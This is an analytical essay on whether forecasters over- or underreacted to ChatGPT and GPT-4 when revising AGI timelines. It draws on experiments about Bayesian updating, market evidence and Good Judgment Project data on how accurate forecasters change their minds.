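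Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has argued that people should change their minds very little after a dramatic event if they already expected events of that kind. One of his examples is whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. He compares two theories, which put the chance of a pandemic caused by a lab leak at 33% and 10% per decade. Someone who finds the theories equally plausible should put the risk at a little over 21%. Proof that COVID-19 was a lab leak would raise that to about 28%. Anyone who would want to ban dangerous virus research at 28% should probably have wanted to at 21%.

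He makes exceptions for events that people had thought nearly impossible and for events that expose a deeper flaw in how people understood the world.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to events that fail to happen. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he considers the fear that sending Ukraine new kinds of weapons would provoke Russia into using a nuclear weapon. Suppose someone starts with even odds that each new weapon carries a 2% risk or no risk at all. After three new weapons are sent without a nuclear attack, they should still put the probability of the 2% risk at 48.5%. Similarly, a few quiet months in AI should hardly change an AGI forecast.

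On this view, someone who expected a striking new language model every year or two should have treated ChatGPT as the next one. Alexander thinks dramatic events still matter because they help people act together. A scandal, for example, can show people who already knew about a problem that everyone else knows too. This fits ChatGPT fairly well, since plenty of people in the industry already knew what language models could do, but after the release each company could see that its rivals and investors knew as well.

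Carlsmith and Alexander both assume that people had a forecast, but most didn't. Machine learning researchers rarely register predictions, as Planned Obsolescence points out. Carlsmith accepts that an old estimate may have been badly wrong, and made without working out how later evidence should change it. Staying consistent with it then has little value, and he recommends saying "oops" and moving straight to the best current estimate. So a large jump in December 2022 was not necessarily irrational. But that doesn't justify the earlier estimate, especially for specialists, who could have been thinking about GPT-3 since 2020.

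The timing of the release was also informative. Alexander's examples make this easy to overlook because lab leaks and terrorist attacks recur, and forecasters estimate how often. The first fluent chatbot can arrive only once, and most people who expected AGI eventually would have expected such a chatbot on the way. Ben could have been certain that one would exist someday and still have learned a lot from seeing it in 2022 instead of 2035. On his numbers, if no such chatbot had appeared by the end of 2022, his probability of AGI by 2040 should have fallen from 20% to 12.5%. Having always expected a chatbot like ChatGPT is therefore a good reason to ignore it only for people who also knew roughly when it would arrive. Clara was one of them, because she had learned this from GPT-3.5 in the spring.

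### Who was surprised?

The most reliable evidence comes from predictions people wrote down in advance. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected the best model to reach 57% on MMLU, and it reached 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%. Steinhardt had predicted even slower progress on MATH than they did, and he thought most of his colleagues were more pessimistic still. So people who kept track of their predictions got a large shock about five months before ChatGPT came out.

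Steinhardt's next set of predictions was much better. In mid-2022 he forecast MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023, and GPT-4 was released in between. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle. This is one person and two benchmarks, but it shows that a specialist who took the results of early 2022 seriously could avoid being very surprised by the test scores that followed ChatGPT's release.

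Most researchers had not made that adjustment. In the AI Impacts survey of mid-2022, respondents thought it would be years before AI could write an essay for a high school history class or answer easily googled questions better than an expert. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached such milestones within months.

Personal testimony supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker evidence because people who were not surprised have less reason to talk about it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had believed that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and said in 2023 that the progress had "completely caught me off guard". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told a US Senate committee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others.

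Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues wrote in *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2024) that many NLP researchers were having an existential crisis over ChatGPT and similar systems. At a leading NLP conference a week after ChatGPT's release, one attendee wondered whether the conference would be the last. But a crisis about their careers doesn't imply that these researchers were surprised about AGI, because a chatbot can make a half-finished dissertation pointless without providing much evidence about when machines will match people at everything else.

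Many specialists were in Ben's position, so a job in AI was no guarantee that someone had already taken the evidence into account. Sam Bowman, then a professor at New York University, checked submissions to a benchmark leaderboard and noticed that more and more of them were simple or old ideas on a larger scale. But he told Quanta Magazine that academic NLP researchers and the industry groups working on scale did not talk to each other much. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, learned from a survey of the field in the summer of 2022 that some colleagues expected scaling to lead to general intelligence. He thought they were crazy and "brushed them off" a few months before ChatGPT came out.

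How much a forecaster should have updated depended on what they had seen and taken seriously before December 2022. Under the example's assumptions, a newcomer could reasonably have moved from 20% to about a third after ChatGPT, and higher after GPT-4. Specialists who had already used GPT-3.5 and adjusted their forecasts should have moved by only a percentage point or two in December, and by more after GPT-4 in March.

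The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed were probably a mixture of the two. Their combined forecast moved by about as much as a likelihood ratio of 2 would justify. Grace and colleagues note that the year before the second survey also brought chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and two widely signed public letters about AI safety. The shift does not look excessive for people who had mostly not expected scaling to work. The nine-year drop on Metaculus is harder to justify, because its users had already taken about 17 years off their forecast before ChatGPT appeared, and many of them had presumably been watching language models closely. Defending that drop would require attributing most of it to GPT-4 and the money that followed.

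## When do people react too much to news, and when too little?

In experiments, people tend to react too little to strong evidence and too much to weak evidence, particularly when the weak evidence is striking. Betting markets and share prices show some of the same pattern. Whether these findings predict overreaction or underreaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore depends on how much forecasters could learn about AGI from them.

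### Edwards's urns

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards compared people's judgements with Bayes' rule. One of his problems involves two urns of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue and the other 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks an urn at random and draws 12 chips from it, eight red and four blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red urn?

Most people say roughly 70% or 80%. The correct answer is 97%:

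- Old odds: 1 to 1.
- A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red urn, and a blue chip 3/7 times as likely, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones.
- The other four red chips multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30.
- New odds: 30 to 1, a probability of 97%.

Someone who says 70% has given the answer that would be right after a single red chip. Edwards called this kind of underreaction conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, first published in 1968, Edwards (2013) estimated that it takes roughly two to five observations to change someone's mind as much as one observation should. He thought people understood what each chip meant but were bad at combining the evidence from several chips.

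### Neglecting the starting point

In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew attention to people overreacting to evidence. People draw confident conclusions from small samples, and they often neglect base rates, like the analyst in the drug example who forgot that most drugs fail.

A person can neglect the base rate and underestimate new evidence at the same time. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2040, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The new odds should be 4 to 9, or 31%. But the forecaster treats the ratio as 2 and the old odds as 1 to 3, which gives 2 to 3, or 40%. The forecaster has overreacted despite underestimating the evidence. From a starting point of 50%, where there is no base rate to neglect, treating the ratio as 2 would have produced an underreaction, to 67% instead of 80%.

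### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

Griffin and Tversky (2002), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, first published in 1992, proposed that people overreact to some news and underreact to other news because they attend mostly to how striking the evidence is and too little to how reliable it is. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gave the example of a letter of recommendation. Readers notice how warm the letter is but take too little account of whether the writer is credible, so they are overconfident when an unreliable writer sends a glowing letter and underconfident when a trustworthy writer offers mild praise.

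The error can be measured with coin tosses. Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and the question is which side. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of heads minus the number of tails. Four heads in five tosses give a difference of three, which justifies 93% confidence in heads, while 32 heads in 60 tosses give a difference of four, which justifies 97%. Yet the five tosses look like better evidence for heads than the 60.

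Griffin and Tversky also varied how different the competing explanations were. In one version, the first explanation implied successes 60% of the time and the second 25%. Ten successes in 12 tries should then have made people 99.9% confident in the first explanation, but the median answer was 90%, so people underreacted. In another version, the second explanation implied successes 50% of the time, so the same results were much weaker evidence. The correct answer fell to 80%, but the median answer fell only to 85%, so people overreacted.

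### Where overreaction turns into underreaction

Phillips and Edwards (1966) found an early hint of this in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, where participants showed less conservatism when each piece of data was less informative. But for decades experimenters mostly studied fairly strong evidence, so they mostly found underreaction.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) ran a card experiment in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They told 500 people about two decks, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and the participant estimated the probability of each deck. The decks had awkward numbers of cards, such as 337, so the right answer was hard to work out. Across rounds, the card's likelihood ratio varied from almost 1, which is nearly worthless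 evidence, to about 20.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. On average, they treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong, with strength measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at cards that should have moved them from 50% to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. In a follow-up with different starting probabilities, the switch came at 68%, a ratio of about 2.1.

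This happens because people can tell which way a card points but are unsure how strongly, so they make a moderate estimate. That estimate is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. Consistent with this, people whose answers were more erratic made larger errors, and errors shrank with practice. In an earlier draft, Augenblick and colleagues also report that participants who could buy evidence bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

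People overreacted to weak cards by only a small amount in percentage points. According to the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers, a card that should have moved people to 55% moved them to about 56%, while one that should have moved them to 90% moved them only to about 83%.

Card decks are artificial, so Augenblick and colleagues ran a second test with 500 basketball fans. They gave each fan a team's true chance of winning at some point in a game, then asked for a new estimate after the next shot went in or missed. A basket early in a game changes a team's chance of winning only slightly, while one near the end can change it a lot. The fans reacted to first-quarter shots about 1.6 times as much as they should have, and to fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds as much as they should have.

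### Checks in betting and financial markets

Real markets are harder to study because nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. Augenblick and colleagues therefore compared two quantities that, by the martingale property, are equal on average for a rational forecaster. The first is belief movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. The second is uncertainty reduction, the fall in p(1 − p). A price that rises by three percentage points and then falls back adds movement without reducing uncertainty. If this happens too often, traders are probably overreacting.

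They applied the test to more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in games and too little towards the end. They found a similar pattern in options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. These options are in effect bets on where the index will stand on a fixed date. The probabilities implied by their prices moved too much until about two weeks before that date, then by the right amount or too little.

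The market evidence is less direct than the experiments because prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, and because base-rate neglect can also cause excess movement. It is still worth taking seriously, mainly because the traders had real money at stake and their errors switched direction in the same way as the fans' errors.

A 2022 forecast of AGI by 2040 resembles a bet placed early in a game, which suggests that forecasters would overreact to news if it was weak evidence. News about a distant outcome is usually weak evidence, but it can be strong. A discovery that made AGI by 2040 almost certain would be strong evidence even 18 years in advance.

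### Has the world changed?

Card and urn problems have a fixed answer, but forecasters often have to work out whether the process producing the news has itself changed. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad and lost its lead in the American market. A decade later Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers move to X-ray manufacturing and shifted significant resources to follow them, but the industry never made the switch.

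Massey and Wu built a laboratory version in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). A computer starts by drawing balls from a mostly red urn. Before each draw, there is a small chance that the computer switches permanently to a mostly blue urn. Participants know that chance and the contents of both urns, but they see only the balls drawn. After each ball, they estimate the probability that the switch has happened.

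Massey and Wu predicted that people would respond mainly to the balls they saw and too little to the system that produced them. If so, people should be most likely to overreact when switches are rare and the urns are similar, because a few blue balls are then weak evidence of a switch, and most likely to underreact when switches are common and the urns are very different.

Their second experiment tested this by comparing cases with the same correct answer. In one case, one urn was 60% red and the other 40%, the chance of a switch was 5% per draw, and the balls came out red, red, red, blue, blue, blue. In another, the urns were 80% and 20% red, the chance of a switch was 15%, and the order was red, red, blue, red, blue, red. The first sequence looks much more like a change, but the correct probability that a switch had happened is about 41% in both. Across such cases, people overestimated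 this probability in stable, noisy settings and underestimated it in unstable, precise ones. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports the same pattern in 30 people who did a similar task in a brain scanner.

The prediction is only about which settings produce more overreaction than others. In Massey and Wu's first experiment, people underreacted in 11 of 12 settings. In the third, participants predicted the colour of the next ball instead of stating a probability, and they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. On average, they first predicted blue when the chance of a switch was only 11% in the most stable and noisy setting, but 90% in the most unstable and precise one.

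Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities stay too close to their previous answer, whereas people choosing between two colours can only change their answer by switching completely. This difference may also matter for AI forecasts, since a researcher could raise their stated probability by too little and still change careers too soon.

### Drift and reversal in share prices

Share prices provide the best-known evidence for both errors outside the laboratory. Bernard and Thomas (1989), in *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift*, ranked US companies by how far their quarterly earnings were above or below what past earnings implied. An investor who bought the top 10% and bet against the bottom 10% would have earned about 4.2% more than a normal return over the next 60 trading days. Prices moved in the right direction on the day of the news and then kept moving that way, as if investors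 had underreacted.

De Bondt and Thaler found evidence of overreaction over longer periods. They tracked the 35 shares that had done worst over three years and the 35 that had done best. In the following three years, the losers beat the market by 19.6% on average, and the winners trailed it by 5.0%. We would expect this if investors had become too gloomy about the losers and too hopeful about the winners.

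Economists dispute both readings. A "normal" return depends on how risky a share is, so if researchers underestimate the risk of companies with good surprises, some of the 4.2% is ordinary compensation for that risk. Bernard and Thomas thought this explanation was unlikely. But the drift was largest in small companies, whose shares cost more to trade, so investors may have understood the news but found it too expensive to act on.

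The objection about debt and risk described earlier applies to the long-run reversal. Most of the losers' gains also came in January, which is hard to explain if investors were gradually correcting a mistake.

In 1998 Eugene Fama, an economist known for defending the view that markets are efficient, objected to the whole body of evidence, arguing that apparent overreactions were about as common as apparent underreactions, as chance would produce. But he accepted that earnings drift had survived repeated testing.

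If both patterns are real, differences in signal strength may explain them. Augenblick and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that investors underreact to an earnings surprise because it is strong evidence about a company's near future, and overreact to a run of good news because it is weak evidence about the distant future. If the same is true of AI, people who saw GPT-4 expected too little from the next model but drew too firm a conclusion about the 2040s.

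### What this implies for the chatbot shock

Suppose first that the releases were strong evidence, ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. Someone who had given AGI by 2040 a 20% chance should then have moved to 71%. A person who made the average error in the card experiment would have reached only 57%. Edwards's finding also suggests underreaction, because GPT-3, PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were a series of observations, and people are bad at combining those. People could have overreacted to ChatGPT on the day they tried it and still have underreacted to the whole series.

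ChatGPT may have been weak evidence, as it was for Clara, the invented specialist who had already used GPT-3.5. She should have moved from 31% to 33% in December 2022, and if she had made the average error on the cards, she would have moved to 34%. On a distribution like Ana's, that extra point shifts the median date by less than a year. An overreaction of several years would need another cause, and the obvious candidate is how striking ChatGPT was. A fluent chatbot is like a glowing letter from a writer whose judgement nobody has checked. Griffin and Tversky's account predicts overreaction in such cases, but no one has measured how large it would be for a chatbot.

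Whether people will overreact or underreact is hardest to predict when the evidence is moderately strong. Ben, the newcomer, saw evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, close to the switching point in the card experiment, so he should have ended up near the correct 33%. But the switching point depends on the setting. On the curve for the basketball fans, it is only about 1.2, and Ben would have stopped at 26%. The 13-year shift among AI researchers also matches a ratio of about 2, so we can't tell from these experiments whether to expect overreaction or underreaction from the researchers.

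Many people saw ChatGPT's release as the start of a new era in AI rather than as one more piece of evidence. Massey and Wu's result predicts overreaction or underreaction depending on what the old era was like. On one view, AI had produced impressive demonstrations for decades without getting close to AGI, so real breaks were rare and demonstrations were weak evidence of one. Overreaction is most likely in that kind of stable, noisy setting. On another view, scaling laws had made a break likely by 2022 and the jump in benchmark scores was a clear sign of one, which would make underreaction more likely. Massey and Wu told their participants the chance of a switch and the contents of the urns, but AI forecasters had to guess the equivalents of both.

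Augenblick and colleagues also assume that people pay attention to the evidence and know which conclusion it supports, so their theory does not cover researchers who dismissed GPT-3 without thinking about it. Participants' errors also shrank with practice, so the average participant may make larger errors than experienced forecasters such as those in the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast hundreds of geopolitical questions.

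Forecasters can cite these experiments to argue that most people updated too little, if they regard GPT-4 as strong evidence, or too much, if they regard it as weak but striking.

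## How do accurate forecasters change their minds?

In the Good Judgment Project's tournament, the most accurate forecasters changed their minds often and in small steps. They could do this mainly because their first forecasts were good. People who start further from the right answer need to revise more, so one large revision after ChatGPT was not necessarily a mistake.

### The tournament

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won it with thousands of volunteers. The questions included whether Angela Merkel would win Germany's 2013 election and whether China would have a significant outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in 2012, according to Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, by former project researcher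 Pavel Atanasov.

Volunteers gave probabilities and could change them at any time until the question closed. The project scored them for every day, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. Each forecast carried over to the next day unless the volunteer changed it, so anyone who ignored important news kept worsening their score. Volunteers could see their scores and rankings throughout the season. They received gift certificates for taking part, but no money for accuracy. After each season, the top 2% became superforecasters and worked in teams the following year.

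Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 volunteers who forecast alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The data covered 481 questions, which stayed open for a median of 81 days. The researchers measured three habits separately. In their example, a forecaster gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose power in Syria by a certain date, later re-enters 25%, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. This forecaster has:

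- an update frequency of three, counting the first forecast but not the repeated one;
- an average step of 28 percentage points, from one step of 20 and one of 36;
- a reconfirmation rate of 25%, because one of the four entries repeated the previous one.

Luck on a few questions could give someone both small updates and good scores. Atanasov and colleagues therefore split each person's questions randomly into two halves, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. They also compared each person's scores with other people's scores on the same questions, since some questions were harder than others.

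### Who did best

The researchers divided the forecasters at the median for frequency (1.6 forecasts a question) and for step size (19 percentage points).

| Steps | Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
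| Large, infrequent | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Discrimination, which measures how well people's probabilities separated the events that happened from those that didn't, accounts for about 0.12 of the 0.14 gap between the best and worst groups. Calibration accounts for only 0.02. People who made large, infrequent changes were somewhat overconfident or underconfident, but they did worse mainly because they were less able to tell which events would happen.

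Reconfirmation mattered much less. Its correlation with error was close to zero, although Atanasov, in Scientific American, described people who often repeated their forecasts as generally inaccurate. A small link appeared only after the researchers accounted for frequency and step size. In that analysis, an otherwise average forecaster who reconfirmed 37% of the time could expect a score of 0.37, against 0.35 for one who almost never did.

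On average, superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and moved 11 percentage points per update, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample. They had teammates and training, so individual skill doesn't fully explain the difference. Among the 175 superforecasters, those who made smaller updates were also more accurate. The number of updates was less closely related to accuracy in this group, perhaps because people who already revise a forecast about four times gain less from a fifth revision.

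### Why "move less" is bad advice

People who revised their forecasts in small steps were already more accurate on their first forecasts, before they had revised anything. Their advantage had shrunk by almost two-thirds by their last forecasts, so step size mostly shows how well people began. Frequent updaters made first forecasts that were no better than average, but their last ones were much better. They also clicked on more news links and knew more about politics, so update frequency seems to reflect how much work people did.

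In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) found more evidence for this in the same data. The closer someone's first forecasts were to the crowd's combined forecast, the more accurate that person was on other questions. This initial closeness predicted accuracy slightly better than step size did, and adding step size to a model that already included it improved the predictions only a little. The researchers caution that such correlations are more useful to people choosing forecasters than to forecasters trying to improve.

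Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with larger and smaller steps to see whether people had reacted too little or too much. In the Assad example, the original forecasts were 25%, 45% and 9%. With steps 30% larger, they become 25%, 51% and about 4%. With steps 30% smaller, they become 25%, 39% and about 14%. The researchers then scored each person's last recalculated forecast on each question.

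About 65% of forecasters would have been more accurate if they had made larger updates, and 25% if they had made smaller ones. The median forecaster would have done best with updates 10% larger. So most people had underreacted slightly, as Edwards's work on conservatism would suggest. But making everyone's updates 20–30% larger reduced the average error by only 0.3%, while making them smaller raised it by up to 4%.

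The Assad example helps explain why the average gain was so small. If Assad stays in power, ending at 4% instead of 9% improves the forecaster's Brier score by about 0.013. If he falls, the lower forecast worsens the score by about 0.18, enough to cancel the gain from 14 correct forecasts.

Anyone who tried to imitate the best forecasters by cutting each revision by 30% would probably have done worse. Choosing people who already made small revisions was far more effective. Their last forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.22, against 0.29 for people who made large revisions.

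But people could learn to forecast better. The project gave about half of its volunteers, chosen at random, an hour of training in using base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts. Trained volunteers were about 8–10% more accurate and revised their forecasts in steps that were 12% smaller, although nobody had told them to take smaller steps. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller steps account for 29% of the benefit. This figure is less certain than the overall benefit because the project could not assign step size at random. Trained volunteers probably took smaller steps because starting from a sensible base rate left them less to correct later.

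### Too much movement, too little confidence

Augenblick and Rabin reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about the tournament. They analysed 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 of the project's forecasters gave for 291 events between 2011 and 2014. If people are rational, their belief movement should equal their uncertainty reduction on average, but these forecasters' movement was 20% greater.

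About 64% of the forecasters revised their probabilities too much, and those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Random errors in stating probabilities would also make forecasts move more. But Augenblick and Rabin calculated that, for such errors to explain the excess, a forecaster who believed the probability was 50% would typically have to misstate it by about 13 percentage points, which they considered implausible.

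A forecaster can change their estimate too much along the way and still finish too close to 50%. Suppose two people start at 50% and see the same four pieces of evidence, three favouring the event and one counting against it, each by a likelihood ratio of 3. The first uses all the evidence, while the second remembers only the latest piece.

| | Start | For | For | Against | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
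| Uses all the evidence | 50% | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Uses only the latest piece | 50% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 75% |

The forgetful forecaster's belief movement is more than four times as large (0.56 against 0.13), yet they end at 75% when the evidence supports 90%. This is the most extreme form of base-rate neglect. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, in a simple model with a long run of such evidence, milder forms also produce more movement and less certainty. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, because the events this forecaster calls 75% likely happen 75% of the time.

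Now suppose we make the forgetful forecaster's steps 30% larger, as in the simulation. The last forecast becomes 82.5%, which is closer to 90%, so the simulation would classify this forecaster as having underreacted. But the swings in the middle would be even larger. The forecaster's problem is forgetting the older evidence, and changing the size of every step cannot fix that.

When Atanasov and colleagues applied Augenblick and Rabin's test to their own sample, people who updated their forecasts in large steps moved them far too much, while those who updated in small steps moved them only slightly too much.

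The 20% figure can reflect mistaken final forecasts as well as overreaction to news. Augenblick and Rabin added the actual outcome to the end of each person's forecasts, so someone who says 90% and never revises it records a very large movement if the event doesn't happen, despite reacting to no news. When they left the outcomes out, the excess rose to 32%, so mistaken final forecasts cannot explain all of it.

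If AI forecasters have the same habit, they could have overreacted to ChatGPT while giving too little weight to the years of progress before it.

### From three months to three decades

Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to settings where "large shifts are far more common". Their examples are professional sport, where one event can change a whole season, and drug trials, where data arrive in a few highly informative releases. AI resembles drug trials in this respect. The public learned GPT-4's exam results all at once on the day of its release, and even a perfect forecaster might have needed to change their forecast a lot that day.

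The researchers doubted that sudden change was a serious problem for their conclusions about politics, because the tournament had covered the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, and because small updates predicted accuracy both on questions where nothing changed and on the others. The second reason is fairly weak. In 73% of questions, the timing mattered and the status quo held, as when a leader was still in office at the deadline. On such questions, gradually lowering the probability of change as the deadline approaches usually improves accuracy. On the remaining questions, small updates predicted accuracy only about a third as strongly, and that link could have been due to chance. The estimate is also imprecise, because only 165 people had answered enough of those questions to be included. A question about whether AGI will arrive by 2040 would belong with these remaining questions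 if it did arrive by then.

Tournament forecasters also learned within months how accurate they had been. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on AGI forecasts, though people can practise on questions about AI that resolve sooner. For example, Epoch AI reports that the median forecasts in one survey were about right for most of five benchmarks of AI research ability.

Skill at forecasting three-month questions about elections probably carries over in part to forecasting AGI. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a 2005 study by Tetlock of experts' political forecasts. Experts who were well calibrated on short-term questions tended to be well calibrated on long-term ones, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation between calibration inside and outside an expert's speciality was 0.39. A good record on election questions therefore still leaves a lot of room for error about AGI.

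AGI forecasters also revise their published forecasts much less often than tournament forecasters do. Samotsvety met in January 2023 because colleagues had asked for an updated estimate for a literature review. Cotra's 2022 revision covered two years of evidence and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 by 20 percentage points, the same as the average revision in the tournament. A revision that covers two years should normally be larger than one that covers a few weeks, so its size alone is a poor sign of the forecaster's skill.

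### Is 25 years a large move?

The tournament results measure changes in probability, so they can't be compared directly with changes in a median date. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes a Metaculus forecast that gave advanced AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029, 50% by 2036 and 75% by 2059. Raising the 2029 probability by 25 percentage points would have moved the median seven years earlier, while lowering the 2059 probability by the same amount would have moved it 23 years later.

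Moving a forecast by a given number of years takes a smaller change in probability when the date is far off, because forecasters spread their probability more thinly there. Samotsvety's forecast in January 2023 put 31% on AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the team's figure for 2100 as 81%. The probability averaged about 1.6 points per year between 2030 and 2050, and less than 0.4 points per year in the second half of the century. The 48-year fall in the AI Impacts forecast for full automation of labour, from 2164 to 2116, may therefore represent a fairly small change in probability.

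The Metaculus shift was probably large. The Decoder reported that in about a year, the date by which users gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving moved from mid-2057 to October 2031. The medians don't show what chance users had originally given to arrival by October 2031. If it was 20%, their probability rose by 30 points, and if it was 10%, by 40. Either would be a very large single step, three or four times a superforecaster's average.

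But Metaculus users spread their 30-point change over a year, an average of two or three points a month. A superforecaster who revised a forecast four times by 11 points each time would move about 44 points in total, counting moves in both directions, on a question that was typically open for less than three months. However, a three-month question is settled by the end of those three months. Metaculus users estimated that general AI was decades away, so they should have expected a year's news to settle only a small part of the question. A 30-point move in that year was therefore unusual, although unusual news could have justified it.

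In the AI Impacts survey, the probability respondents gave to high-level machine intelligence by 2047 rose by an estimated 17 percentage points in a little over a year, slightly less than the average single forecast update in the tournament.

Changes in percentage points can also mislead, because the same evidence moves a forecast less when it is near 0% or 100%. In a Metaculus question by Anthony (2016), *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?*, forecasters directly give the probability of reaching a threshold. To reach parity, a machine must pass as a human scientist when expert interviewers question both by text. In late 2025 the forecast stood at 96%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise that by only two points, but would raise a 20% forecast by 13.

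When 1,386 people had answered Anthony's question, their median was 97.5% but their mean was 83.2%, so some of them must have given much lower probabilities, which they had plenty of room to revise. Large revisions by those people would barely have changed the median.

Published medians also don't track individuals, so outsiders can't use them to calculate the size of anyone's updates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the AI Impacts median fell because researchers learned from progress in AI or because people have long tended to place AGI about 15–25 years away. That tendency fits the 2023 median, about 24 years away, but not the 2022 median, 37 years away. The review suggests that the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly, may help distinguish real updating from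 noise.

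## Can the shift be tested before anyone knows when AGI arrives?

The revisions alone can't show whether forecasters overreacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The test for excess movement can work before a question resolves, but it needs data on many unrelated questions, and the arrival of AGI is a single question. The same mathematics is more useful for estimating how surprising the revisions were and for distinguishing a reasonable trend in someone's forecasts from a mistake.

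### Why movement should match uncertainty reduction

Belief movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average for a rational forecaster, whatever the news is and however it arrives. The proof by Augenblick and Rabin starts with a single step. Let p be the probability today and q the probability after the next piece of news. For that one step:

- Movement is (q − p)².
- Uncertainty reduction is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q).
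- Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying out leaves (2p − 1)(p − q).

The martingale property means that q equals p on average, so p − q averages zero. The forecaster knows 2p − 1 before the news arrives, so multiplying p − q by it still gives an average of zero. The same holds at every later step, so the totals also match on average.

We can check this with the earlier example of two fair coins. The person waiting for two heads starts at 25%, where the uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, they go to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. If it lands tails, they go straight to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty they started with.

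Excess movement is the difference between the two quantities. It is positive whenever someone below 50% moves up or someone above 50% moves down. Forecasters who make such moves too often are abandoning confident positions without enough reason, and the 20% excess in the tournament data suggests that forecasters there did so. For someone at exactly 50%, the formula's 2p − 1 term is zero, so the test cannot detect a mistake in their next step, however large.

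### One forecaster's revisions

Suppose an invented forecaster, Dina, gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance before ChatGPT, 40% after it and 60% after GPT-4.

- Movement: 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.
- Uncertainty reduction: (0.2 × 0.8) − (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.16 − 0.24 = −0.08.
- Excess movement: 0.08 − (−0.08) = 0.16.

Dina moved a lot and ended up less certain than she began, which looks like overreaction. But she may have had good reasons. Say she thought there was a 50% chance that the next chatbot would be so disappointing that it ruled out AGI by 2040, and a 50% chance that it would be good enough to justify 40%. Having seen ChatGPT, she thought there was a one-in-three chance that GPT-4 would rule out AGI by 2040, and a two-in-three chance that it would justify 60%. Her probability at each stage is the average of what she expected to believe next, so she is perfectly rational. These are the paths her forecast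 could have taken:

| Path | Chance | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0%, 0% | 1/2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 20%, 40%, 0% | 1/6 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 20%, 40%, 60% | 1/3 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If Dina was rational, she therefore had a one-in-three chance of producing an excess of 0.16. Her score shows that the news pointed in one direction, but not whether she interpreted it correctly.

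Augenblick and Rabin also calculate how much a single forecaster must move, up to the day the question resolves, before we can reject rationality with 95% confidence. For someone who starts at 20%, their formula gives about 2.2. To reach that, Dina would have to swing between 20% and 60% more than a dozen times. The formula is conservative, so the true limit is probably lower, but it is unlikely to be close to 0.08.

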